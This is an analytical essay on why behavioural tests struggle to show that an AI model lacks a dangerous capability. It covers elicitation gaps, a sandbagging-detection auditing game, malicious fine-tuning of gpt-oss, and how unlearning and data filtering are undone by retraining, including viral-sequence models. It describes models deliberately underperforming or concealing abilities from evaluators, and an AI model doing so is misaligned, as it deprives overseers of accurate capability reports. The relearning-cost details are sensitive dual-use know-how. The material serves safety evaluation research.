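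The two models now give the same reply to every input, so even a skilled evaluator who sees only the replies can't tell them apart. This step is almost true by definition. The theory's main contribution is the condition under which such an imitation exists, and a more capable model may well meet that condition. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating.

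The example also shows why failure is a poor sign of concealment. A detector that treated every failure on the coarse judge's test as concealment would flag the examinee that mistakes 8 for 3 and miss the one that is hiding something.

Real judges can miss distinctions without their users noticing. Riegler and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 225 attempts to get harmful content out of Claude Sonnet 4, and it scored 40% of them as successful. One of the researchers then read the responses to those attempts and found no usable harmful content. GPT-4o had often mistaken a well-structured refusal for compliance. That error made Claude look more dangerous than it was, but a judge that couldn't tell a sound new idea from nonsense would make a model look less dangerous than it is.

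### How well do the assumptions hold?

Under Mahran's theory, a weaker examinee is certain to fail only if the evaluator probes exhaustively or happens to try both items of a pair that the examinee confuses. Nobody can try every possible prompt, and Mahran does not estimate how many would be enough. Language models can also pass the echo test by copying their input, without understanding anything. Mahran acknowledges this, and treats the ability to draw a distinction as necessary but not sufficient for a task. Passing an echo test is therefore very weak evidence that a language model can plan an experiment. The imitation result doesn't depend on exhaustive probing, because an evaluator who sees fewer replies has even less evidence.

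The theory also assumes that the same input always gets the same reply. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so an examinee that confuses two items may pass on both by luck. If it gives an acceptable reply to one item with probability $\lambda$, it can do so for the other with probability at most $1-\lambda$, so its chance of passing on both is at most 1/4. If the evaluator tries each item $m$ times, the chance of passing every time is at most $4^{-m}$, so repeated trials make randomness a minor problem. Memory is a bigger problem, because an agent that keeps notes may behave differently on its thousandth task than on its first, and the theorem does not cover such agents.

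The most doubtful assumption is that the strong model can work out how the weaker model would answer every question, including which mistakes it would make. The theorem proves that a rule for doing this exists, but not that the strong model could find or follow it. An evaluator who had the weaker model might notice an imperfect imitation. But evaluators usually have no such model, and a strange pattern of mistakes could also come from a model that really has unusual weaknesses. A model concealing an ability would therefore only need to look plausibly weak, which is easier than copying a particular model exactly.

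If a model imitates a harmless one perfectly, giving the same replies to every possible input, nobody can get dangerous help from it, including attackers. The hidden ability matters if somebody later changes the model, or if the imitation fails under conditions the testers did not sample. For a deployed system with fixed weights, the rare conditions that Srivastava describes are the greater worry.

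The theorem does not cover further training. Fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small set of examples, alters the model's weights, and Mahran counts the result as a different agent. An evaluator with white-box access can therefore train a model on the dangerous task and see how fast it improves. Researchers have recovered deliberately hidden abilities in this way. If a handful of examples is enough to produce expert work, the original model probably had most of the ability already, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it. This inference gets weaker as the training gets longer, because the model may be learning the skill from the new examples.

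If fine-tuning fails to produce the capability, that doesn't prove the capability is absent, because somebody with better data might succeed. But if the weights are open, users can do the same fine-tuning, so trying it directly tests the claim that the model lacks the capability.

### When is a narrow claim good enough?

Defenders of behavioural tests can accept these limits and reply that a regulator may not need to know everything a model could ever do, only whether a certain kind of person could use it to do a certain kind of harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think that tests cannot establish upper bounds on capability but could in principle assess the risk of misuse. To assess that risk, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work.

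Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. They lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart expected evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, and judged that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of what was needed. These advantages also provide less reassurance about a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because it could use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

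Evaluators also have to connect the test to the harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An *inability argument* is a safety case based on the system being unable to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer describes how the model could cause harm, chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous work, and tests the model on them. The developer must then justify each step, including why failing the test shows that the model can't do the proxy task. The argument is strongest when the proxy task is easier than the real one, or is a step that no attacker could avoid.

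Even a precise claim can depend heavily on a detail that the test didn't measure. Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones, starting each model ten times from a prepared position before each milestone. All the runs failed. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts at a milestone an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

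If the four milestones are equally hard, forty failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8% at each. When every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of getting them within $B$ attempts is at most $(B-3) \times 0.088^4$. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the range to 185. But if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the same forty failures limit its chance to below 1% for only 10 attempts. People who use an agent to build something can usually save partial results, so 10 will often be the more realistic number.

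Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this. If 5% of users know a trick that makes every attempt succeed, a test of randomly chosen users would put the success rate at 5% for each milestone. Multiplying those rates gives a 0.25% chance of passing two in a row, but the true chance is 5%, because the users who pass the first milestone are the ones who know the trick.

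A narrow claim can therefore be convincing if it concerns a closed model with fixed tools, users less skilled than the testers, and a task that testers can repeat many times in a realistic form. There must also be no good reason to suspect that the model behaves differently when tested. A claim that novices will rarely complete a particular laboratory procedure with a particular model could meet these conditions if the trial were much larger than the one in 2025.

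Anthropic's claim that its model has not crossed the CB-2 threshold is much harder to support in this way. The threshold concerns well-funded teams, who may be as good as the testers at getting work out of the model. It also concerns novel weapons, and nobody can draw a representative sample of tasks that no one has thought of yet. The expert exercises are evidence of how the model performed on those problems, but they do not provide a $3/n$ limit that applies to the threshold.

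## How much capability do evaluators fail to bring out?

Evaluators can't tell from a score alone whether they have missed very little of what a model can do or most of it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. With different software around it, Astra scored 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. An evaluator with only the standard scores would have concluded that Astra trailed a rival and fell well short of people, who can solve every game. If a regulator had set a danger threshold at 90%, the evaluator would have reported that Astra lacked the capability.

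The setups differ mainly in what the model retains. In the standard setup, the ARC Prize foundation gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. OpenAI runs its models this way in its own products, so the adapted setup is closer to what ordinary users get.

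ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has fuller results for an earlier version of the model, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 sensibly asked Anthropic for scores at several budgets, but such scores can still mislead if they all come from one setup. On the standard setup here, each step from medium effort upwards added less than the one before: 16 points, then 4.5, then 3.4. An evaluator who saw only those results would naturally have concluded that the model was approaching its ceiling somewhere in the sixties. That would have been wrong by more than 30 points, because the curve was levelling off at the limit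 of the setup. Spending more money would not have revealed the mistake either, since every run on the standard setup cost more than every run on the adapted one.

Reading the model's transcripts doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize replayed the models' moves alongside their reasoning and, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, attributed the failures to the models. One fault it identified was that a model could beat a level without learning the game from it.

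OpenAI then looked at the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. A model that loses its reasoning after every action will look a lot like one that can't learn from experience, though this result doesn't prove that ARC Prize was wrong about GPT-5.5, let alone about another company's model.

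ARC Prize's choice was reasonable because it wanted to compare models fairly, without crediting a model with the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it. The Decoder reports a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made setup and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But evaluators who claim that a dangerous capability is absent have to count the builder's ingenuity, because an attacker can supply some too. An attacker may need a setup to work on only one task.

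GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on the official version of a puzzle test, so OpenAI went looking for the fault. A developer has much less reason to question a low score on a test of weapons-related skill, because a low score makes the model easier to release.

### Where the gap comes from

An elicitation gap can come from the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing power spent on reasoning, or a lack of further training.

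Prompts can change how a model approaches a problem as well as how it understands the problem. Retrodict, a system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, requires the model to check each guess about a game's rules against the recorded history before it makes another move. A model may be able to do this check but not do it unless asked.

Tools let a model hand over work it does badly or slowly. In a separate exercise, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, and the model wrote its own programs for reading the board, searching for routes and planning moves. In a maze with guards, it started with a navigation program, then wrote others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. An evaluator who withholds a code interpreter therefore also withholds every tool the model would have built with it.

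Repeated attempts help most when there is a way to pick out the good ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for an earlier ARC test in which independent agents each write and test a program that solves the puzzle. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. A single attempt by one agent would lack both the variety of solutions and the checking. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard.

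Using more computing power for reasoning lets a model work through more steps before it answers and detect when a line of reasoning has failed. But more reasoning doesn't always improve results. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. Evaluators therefore can't test only the middle setting and assume the others would give similar results.

Unlike other elicitation methods, further training changes the weights. It can remove refusals, get the model used to the form of a task, or supply knowledge the model lacked. Outsiders need either the weights or the developer's permission to do it, so it is the part of elicitation they are least able to do themselves.

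Small losses from each of these can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, give a simple illustration. If a test falls short in nine independent respects, and each one preserves 95% of the model's ability, the test will show

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63$$

or 63% of what the model can do. If each preserves 90%, the test will show only 39%. In practice the factors aren't independent, and a strong tool may make up for a weak prompt. But the example shows how an evaluator could make nine choices that each look nearly harmless and still miss more than half of the model's ability.

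Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 used an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run on a single graphics card for nine hours with no internet connection. Its agents saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files they could consult after their working memory had filled up. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the standard setup, though the two scores may not come from the same games. Frieder found no single component that explained the result. An evaluator who tried the improvements one at a time could have concluded that none mattered much.

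### Can evaluators allow for the gap?

If evaluators usually missed about the same amount of capability, they could add that margin to their scores and call the total an upper bound. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues studied published techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among answers. They estimated how much training compute would have produced the same gain as each technique. Most techniques were equivalent to more than five times the original training compute, and some to more than twenty times. Applying them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

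METR's 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation advise evaluators to read through failed attempts and separate real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals or misused tools, which a bit more work could probably fix. This is good advice, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that the sorting can be hard. ARC Prize read the failures, and the lost reasoning still looked like a weakness in the model.

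The 2023 figures are now mostly of historical interest because developers have since built many of those techniques into their products. Newer measurements don't suggest a standard margin to replace them. Faisal reports that the adapted setup raised Gemini 4 Argon's score from 49.8% to 97.5%, so the standard setup had shown about half of what the model could do. It had shown about 70% of what GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

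These figures also only measure the difference between two attempts at elicitation. On the day OpenAI published its improved score of 38.3%, the community leaderboard recorded a score of 100% on the public games for Tycho, a system by three outside researchers that cost $2,986 to run. The comparison isn't fair, because Tycho may have used a different model and its designers could study the public games beforehand. Still, OpenAI had tripled its score, and it would have been easy to stop there and conclude that the gap was closed. Evaluators can tell when a system has reached the maximum score on a puzzle test, but nobody knows the maximum for help with designing a weapon.

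### Outdated tests in academic papers

A regulator who wants evidence from outside the company may turn to academic papers, many of which report that AI can't do some professional task. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of this literature, Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers, published between January 2022 and April 2026, that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

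The study measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best available using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Across the 12,668 papers for which this gap could be calculated, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

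Part of that gap may come from guesswork about test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers the auditors could read in full gave these dates, so the auditors estimated the rest. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third as large. If researchers often ran their tests earlier than the auditors assumed, the larger figure is too high. The gap may also be smaller in these papers because researchers who report their dates take more care to use recent models.

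The missing configuration details are a more direct problem for claims that a system lacks a capability. Among papers that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed in the full text whether reasoning was on or off. The auditors estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone may therefore read that "AI" failed at diagnosis when the study tested a small, old model with no tools and perhaps with reasoning turned off.

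Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, and they note that a study behind the frontier isn't necessarily wrong. Some of the findings would probably hold for current models. But such a paper gives a regulator little reason to believe that a current model lacks an ability, and when it omits the settings, it is weak evidence even about the model tested.

### Auditors against underperforming models

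The gaps described so far came from evaluators' own choices. A model may also score below its true ability because the model or its developer deliberately lowers the score. Researchers call this sandbagging. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, published the results of a contest that tested whether auditors could detect it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some of the tests and three were honest. A blue team of three or four auditors had to identify the underperformers and the tests affected. The auditors also had a weaker model that they knew to be honest, for comparison.

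| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 more person-hours |
| What the auditors could do | Read transcripts, try different prompts, examine the models' activations | Also train the models, on up to 16 worked examples from a stronger model |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In phase one, the auditors missed one of the two underperforming models and accused all three honest ones. They would have got three of the five right by declaring every model honest. They had relied heavily on transcripts and prompting, and the honest models often looked suspicious. Searching the activations for signs of deception correctly flagged one underperformer, but it also produced false alarms, and the auditors found the results hard to trust.

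Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, both underperforming models reached their full level, which is how the auditors found the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

Not knowing why a model scored low is a serious problem for auditors trying to prove concealment, but a much smaller one for auditors checking a claim that the model lacks a capability. Checking that claim only requires knowing how well the model can do, so a higher score after one demonstration is useful whether the earlier score was low because of deceit, a confusing question or an unfamiliar format. Auditors can therefore train every model on a few demonstrations and record the higher score without determining whether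 the model was hiding its ability.

The motive still matters for other purposes. If a developer has rigged one test, a regulator will want to recheck everything else the developer has reported, and may want to impose a penalty. A jump in the score after training would justify asking questions, but it would not be enough to find the developer guilty.

Taylor and colleagues are cautious about how far their results extend. They had ten models, counting an easier practice round, and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate how often such methods succeed. Both underperforming models in the main contest came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The tests had clear right answers, which a task like planning a research project does not. The red team built in the underperformance deliberately, and it may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises in other ways.

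One-shot training is most useful for dangers that people already understand, because the demonstration had to come from the same kind of task as the one on which the model was underperforming. When the researchers trained the models on other tasks, the hidden performance did not reliably return. Auditors therefore need at least one correct answer to the dangerous question. In the contest, they got it from a stronger model, and for a known laboratory procedure, an expert could write it. For the novel weapons covered by Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, there may be no correct answer on record, no stronger model that could supply one, and very good reasons not to commission one.

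### Training a model to do its worst

Some developers have used training on a larger scale to estimate the most harm a model could do. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Users can retrain such models to stop refusing dangerous requests, so Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to imitate a capable attacker, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

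Researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model could browse the web during this training. For cybersecurity, it practised on capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden answer) in an environment where it could write and run code. The researchers then compared the retrained models with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous capability.

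The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" threshold in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This is a much better argument that the capability is absent than a low score from the ordinary model. Behavioural tests can't prove that nobody could do better, but most attackers have less computing power, data and experience of training models than OpenAI. The argument also depends on an earlier judgement, like Anthropic's comparison of each model with the one before it, so any mistake in judging o3 would affect the conclusion about gpt-oss.

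The comparison with other open models supports the claim that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing danger. That may be a good reason to release a model, but it does not show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If every developer used the same argument, the total risk could grow considerably even if each release were only slightly more capable than the last.

The result can also become outdated, because people can still download gpt-oss and combine it with training methods, tools and data that did not exist in August 2025. A developer can retest a closed model every few months and withdraw it if the result changes. Open weights cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded them, so the developer has to leave enough room below the threshold at release to cover future improvements.

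An outsider who wanted to repeat the study would already have the weights, which is the part that most outsiders lack. They would also need:

- enough computing power to run reinforcement learning on a large model, and engineers who know how to do it
- a set of dangerous tasks with reliable grading, which in biology means experts, and material that should not circulate freely
- the same tests and comparison models that OpenAI used, or good substitutes
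- secure premises, because success would produce a model that someone had deliberately made more dangerous

A government institute could assemble all of this, but a university group would struggle, especially with the biology tasks. For a closed model, the outsider would also need the developer to hand over the weights or do the training on the outsider's instructions. The second arrangement is easier to agree on, but then the outsider has to confirm that the developer trained the right model and made a real effort.

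If even a serious attempt at fine-tuning has little effect, the cause may be poor data or badly chosen settings rather than a lack of ability. The model might also resist the training. An evaluator can rule out some of these explanations by using the same method on a model that is known to have the ability but performs badly without training. If the method works on that model and fails on the one under test, the failure is better evidence that the ability is missing. An outsider who has to rely on a developer's fine-tuning should ask to see that comparison.

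## Can outsiders check a claim that dangerous knowledge was removed or never learned?

Outsiders can check such a claim by retraining the model and seeing whether the knowledge comes back. If a little unrelated training restores it, the developer had only hidden it. If a lot of training on the subject doesn't restore it, the claim holds against attackers with similar resources, although no test can show that a model could never learn something. Knowledge that developers tried to remove after training has usually come back quickly. When developers kept the knowledge out from the start, models took longer to learn it in some tests, but not in all.

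### Two claims with one name

Researchers use "unlearning" for two different claims: that certain training data no longer influences a model, and that the model no longer has a certain ability. They first proposed unlearning to protect privacy and copyright, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), and the first claim is the one that matters for those purposes. Someone who asks a company to delete their medical records wants a model equivalent to one that was never trained on them. The usual benchmark is therefore a model retrained from scratch without the records. If nobody can tell the edited model from the retrained one, the records have no influence left.

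But a model can have an ability without any influence from the data in question. If a developer deletes one virologist's papers and retrains the model, it may still learn the same facts from textbooks. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) points out that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content without being explicitly trained on it.

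Data can also influence a model without giving it the ability in question. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predict protein sequences, trained with and without viral proteins. At every size, the models trained on viral proteins were better at predicting viral sequences. But in models with up to 150 million parameters, this training made no significant difference to how well they predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

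A regulator worried about weapons needs to know that a model lacks the dangerous knowledge and will continue to lack it, whereas a company honouring a deletion request only has to show that it removed the data's influence on the model. According to the interim report, a model should ideally remain unable to show the unwanted behaviour when people try to extract the knowledge, when they ask in a foreign language, and after small amounts of further training.

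### How unlearning works

Researchers often measure dangerous knowledge with a multiple-choice test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of over $200,000. They asked about knowledge that precedes, resembles or forms part of the dangerous knowledge, to avoid publishing a weapons manual.

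The same project produced an unlearning method whose later version is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on the model's activations.

1. The developer collects a *forget set* of texts on the dangerous subject and a *retain set* of ordinary texts, and keeps an unaltered copy of the model.
2. The developer picks a layer of the network and a random direction for its activations.
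3. Training adjusts the weights so that texts from the forget set produce activations close to that random direction.
4. The same training penalises any change in the activations that texts from the retain set produce.

Let $M(x)$ be the activations that text $x$ produces in the model under alteration, and $M_0(x)$ those in the unaltered copy. With $x_f$ from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set, training minimises

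$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the random direction, $c$ sets how far to push the activations, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight to give preserving everything else. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes this random target and some variants. The later layers of the network receive noise whenever the dangerous subject comes up, so the model answers badly. But the formula doesn't require training to erase the facts from the weights, because scrambling the activations on that subject is enough to satisfy it.

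RMU does lower the scores. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a model with seven billion parameters got 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions right before RMU and 29.9% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only one percentage point. The researchers took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, out of four, as its answer, so the model couldn't lower its score by refusing to answer.

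A drop like this shows that the model, as released, can't pick out the right answers to these questions in this form. *The WMDP Benchmark* goes further and treats a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. That inference is reasonable for an unaltered model but much less so after unlearning, because the developer has trained the model to do badly on this kind of material.

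A model could also score well above chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

### The relearning studies of 2024

Łucki and colleagues retrained the altered model on ten examples from the retain set. These examples were unrelated to the test questions, so they could not have taught the model the answers. They also retrained models altered with a second unlearning method, NPO, and models given ordinary training to refuse dangerous questions.

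| Protection | Biology score with protection | After training on ten unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Training to refuse | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Without protection, the score was 64.4%. After training on a thousand unrelated examples, all three models had fully recovered. The researchers also got the RMU model to 64.7% without changing its weights, by altering its activations as it ran. RMU was supposed to provide stronger protection than refusal training, but in this test the researchers recovered more of the knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained one.

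Retraining a model on the forbidden subject may simply teach it the answers again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. Because the facts were independent, any improvement on the 157 had to come from information still in the weights. For facts the model had learned in its original training, this retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the unaltered model reached after the same retraining.

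Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. Let $\theta$ be the weights after training, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

which means that the altered weights carry no information about it. If the true year were 1949, the weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. For a fact that nobody could guess, this brings the two claims about unlearning together, because a model with no trace of the fact can't state it. It does not do so for skills, or for facts that follow from other facts, because the model may be able to work those out again.

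### Has unlearning improved since?

Some newer methods are far more durable under the same test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that when RMU was combined with one newer technique, accuracy on a set of cybersecurity questions still rose from 28.0% to 50.5% after retraining on other questions. With a different combination of new methods, accuracy on biology questions rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%, which is about chance. The subjects differ, so the methods may not explain the whole difference. Still, even after retraining on four-fifths of the forgotten facts, the second model recovered almost none of the rest.

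Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that retraining a model on one WMDP subject brought back what it had supposedly forgotten about another. Cybersecurity questions can't teach a model biology, so the biology knowledge must still have been in the weights. Unrelated training did not restore the knowledge in these experiments, unlike in the 2024 tests. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an extra stage of training that reduced recovery for every unlearning method tested but also slightly weakened the model's other knowledge. Recovery still increased with the share of forbidden material in the retraining data.

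A regulator who compared developers by their models' scores after unlearning could easily choose the wrong one. According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), on three of the four models studied, the methods that looked best before retraining were the ones whose effects retraining reversed most. One method had lowered a model's score on dangerous questions by damaging the model so badly that it got only 26% on general questions. Retraining raised the general score to 55% and the score on dangerous questions by about 17 points.

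Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed methods through mid-2026 and concluded that none achieves "true forgetting". They define this as equivalence to a model retrained without the forbidden data, which is the same standard used for privacy. A method could fail that standard and still make a dangerous ability take more effort or money to recover than an attacker would spend. The relearning results are therefore better evidence against most current methods than the survey's conclusion is.

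### Models that never read the material

Data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping the material out of training. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a final stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

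The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens. They compared it with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on dangerous subjects after it has learned about them. The two defences performed about equally well before any retraining, but filtering lasted more than ten times as long under it. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

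Filtering didn't stop the models from using information they were given. The researchers made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both defences was harder to attack than a model with only one. But every defence failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the abstracts.

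O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can supply the right papers could also read them without a model. This is reasonable when a single abstract contains the answer, but less reassuring if the model can combine fifty papers that a novice would struggle to understand. Their models were too weak to test this, and their questions measured knowledge, not the ability to plan laboratory work.

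The cost of undoing a filter depends mainly on the data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these long retraining runs takes about $50 of computing, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Those figures don't include collecting suitable texts, which O'Brien and colleagues think could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and may be even harder for truly dangerous material. Once an attacker has the texts and can run a hundred steps of training, running thousands more costs very little.

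### Why durability depends on the measure

A November 2026 study makes filtering look much weaker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of smaller models and then retrained the models on medical papers. They counted how many tokens of retraining each model needed to predict medical text as well as a model trained without a filter. They also tested a new defence, which interrupts training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

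| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, restoring the lost performance took about twenty times as much text with suppression as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. But even with suppression, it took only 2.09 million tokens, or about twenty books of text, compared with roughly one book for filtering alone.

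One book undid the filter in one study, but 305 million tokens did not undo the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different models and subjects and, most importantly, different tests of whether the filter had been undone. The first tested whether the model could predict the next word of a medical paper as well as before, which may largely mean picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers again. *Deep Ignorance* tested for correct answers to specific questions about dangerous biology, which require particular facts that may appear in only a few documents. Depending on the test, a developer could truthfully describe the same kind of safeguard as lasting for 100,000 tokens or for hundreds of millions.

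The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks data filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models. It adds that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities. A developer may therefore remove everything that looks dangerous and still leave in the documents that produce a dangerous ability.

### Biological models trained without viruses

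Filtering training data is also the usual safeguard for specialised models of genetic and protein sequences. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Several teams have since tested whether later training teaches Evo 2 what the filtering excluded.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, retrained a version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect people. They then tested whether it could tell which mutations help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies, although that virus was not in the retraining data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than guessing and the retrained one scored 0.59. The retraining therefore restored some ability, but anyone who wanted it could already get better results from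 an existing specialised tool, which scored 0.8.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a quicker recovery on an easier measure. After less than an hour of training on related species, using one high-end graphics processor, Evo 2 could predict the sequences of a viral species it had not seen about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had trained on. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that some of the knowledge can persist in a model's hidden layers despite the filter, so recovering it may not require retraining.

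Neither study could measure how much of the lost ability had returned, because nobody had trained an Evo 2 without the filter. Maiwald and colleagues addressed this by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model, with up to three billion parameters. Filtering made the larger versions clearly worse on viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. Larger models cost more to retrain, but retraining even the largest cost under $80. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so a lack of data would not prevent this retraining.

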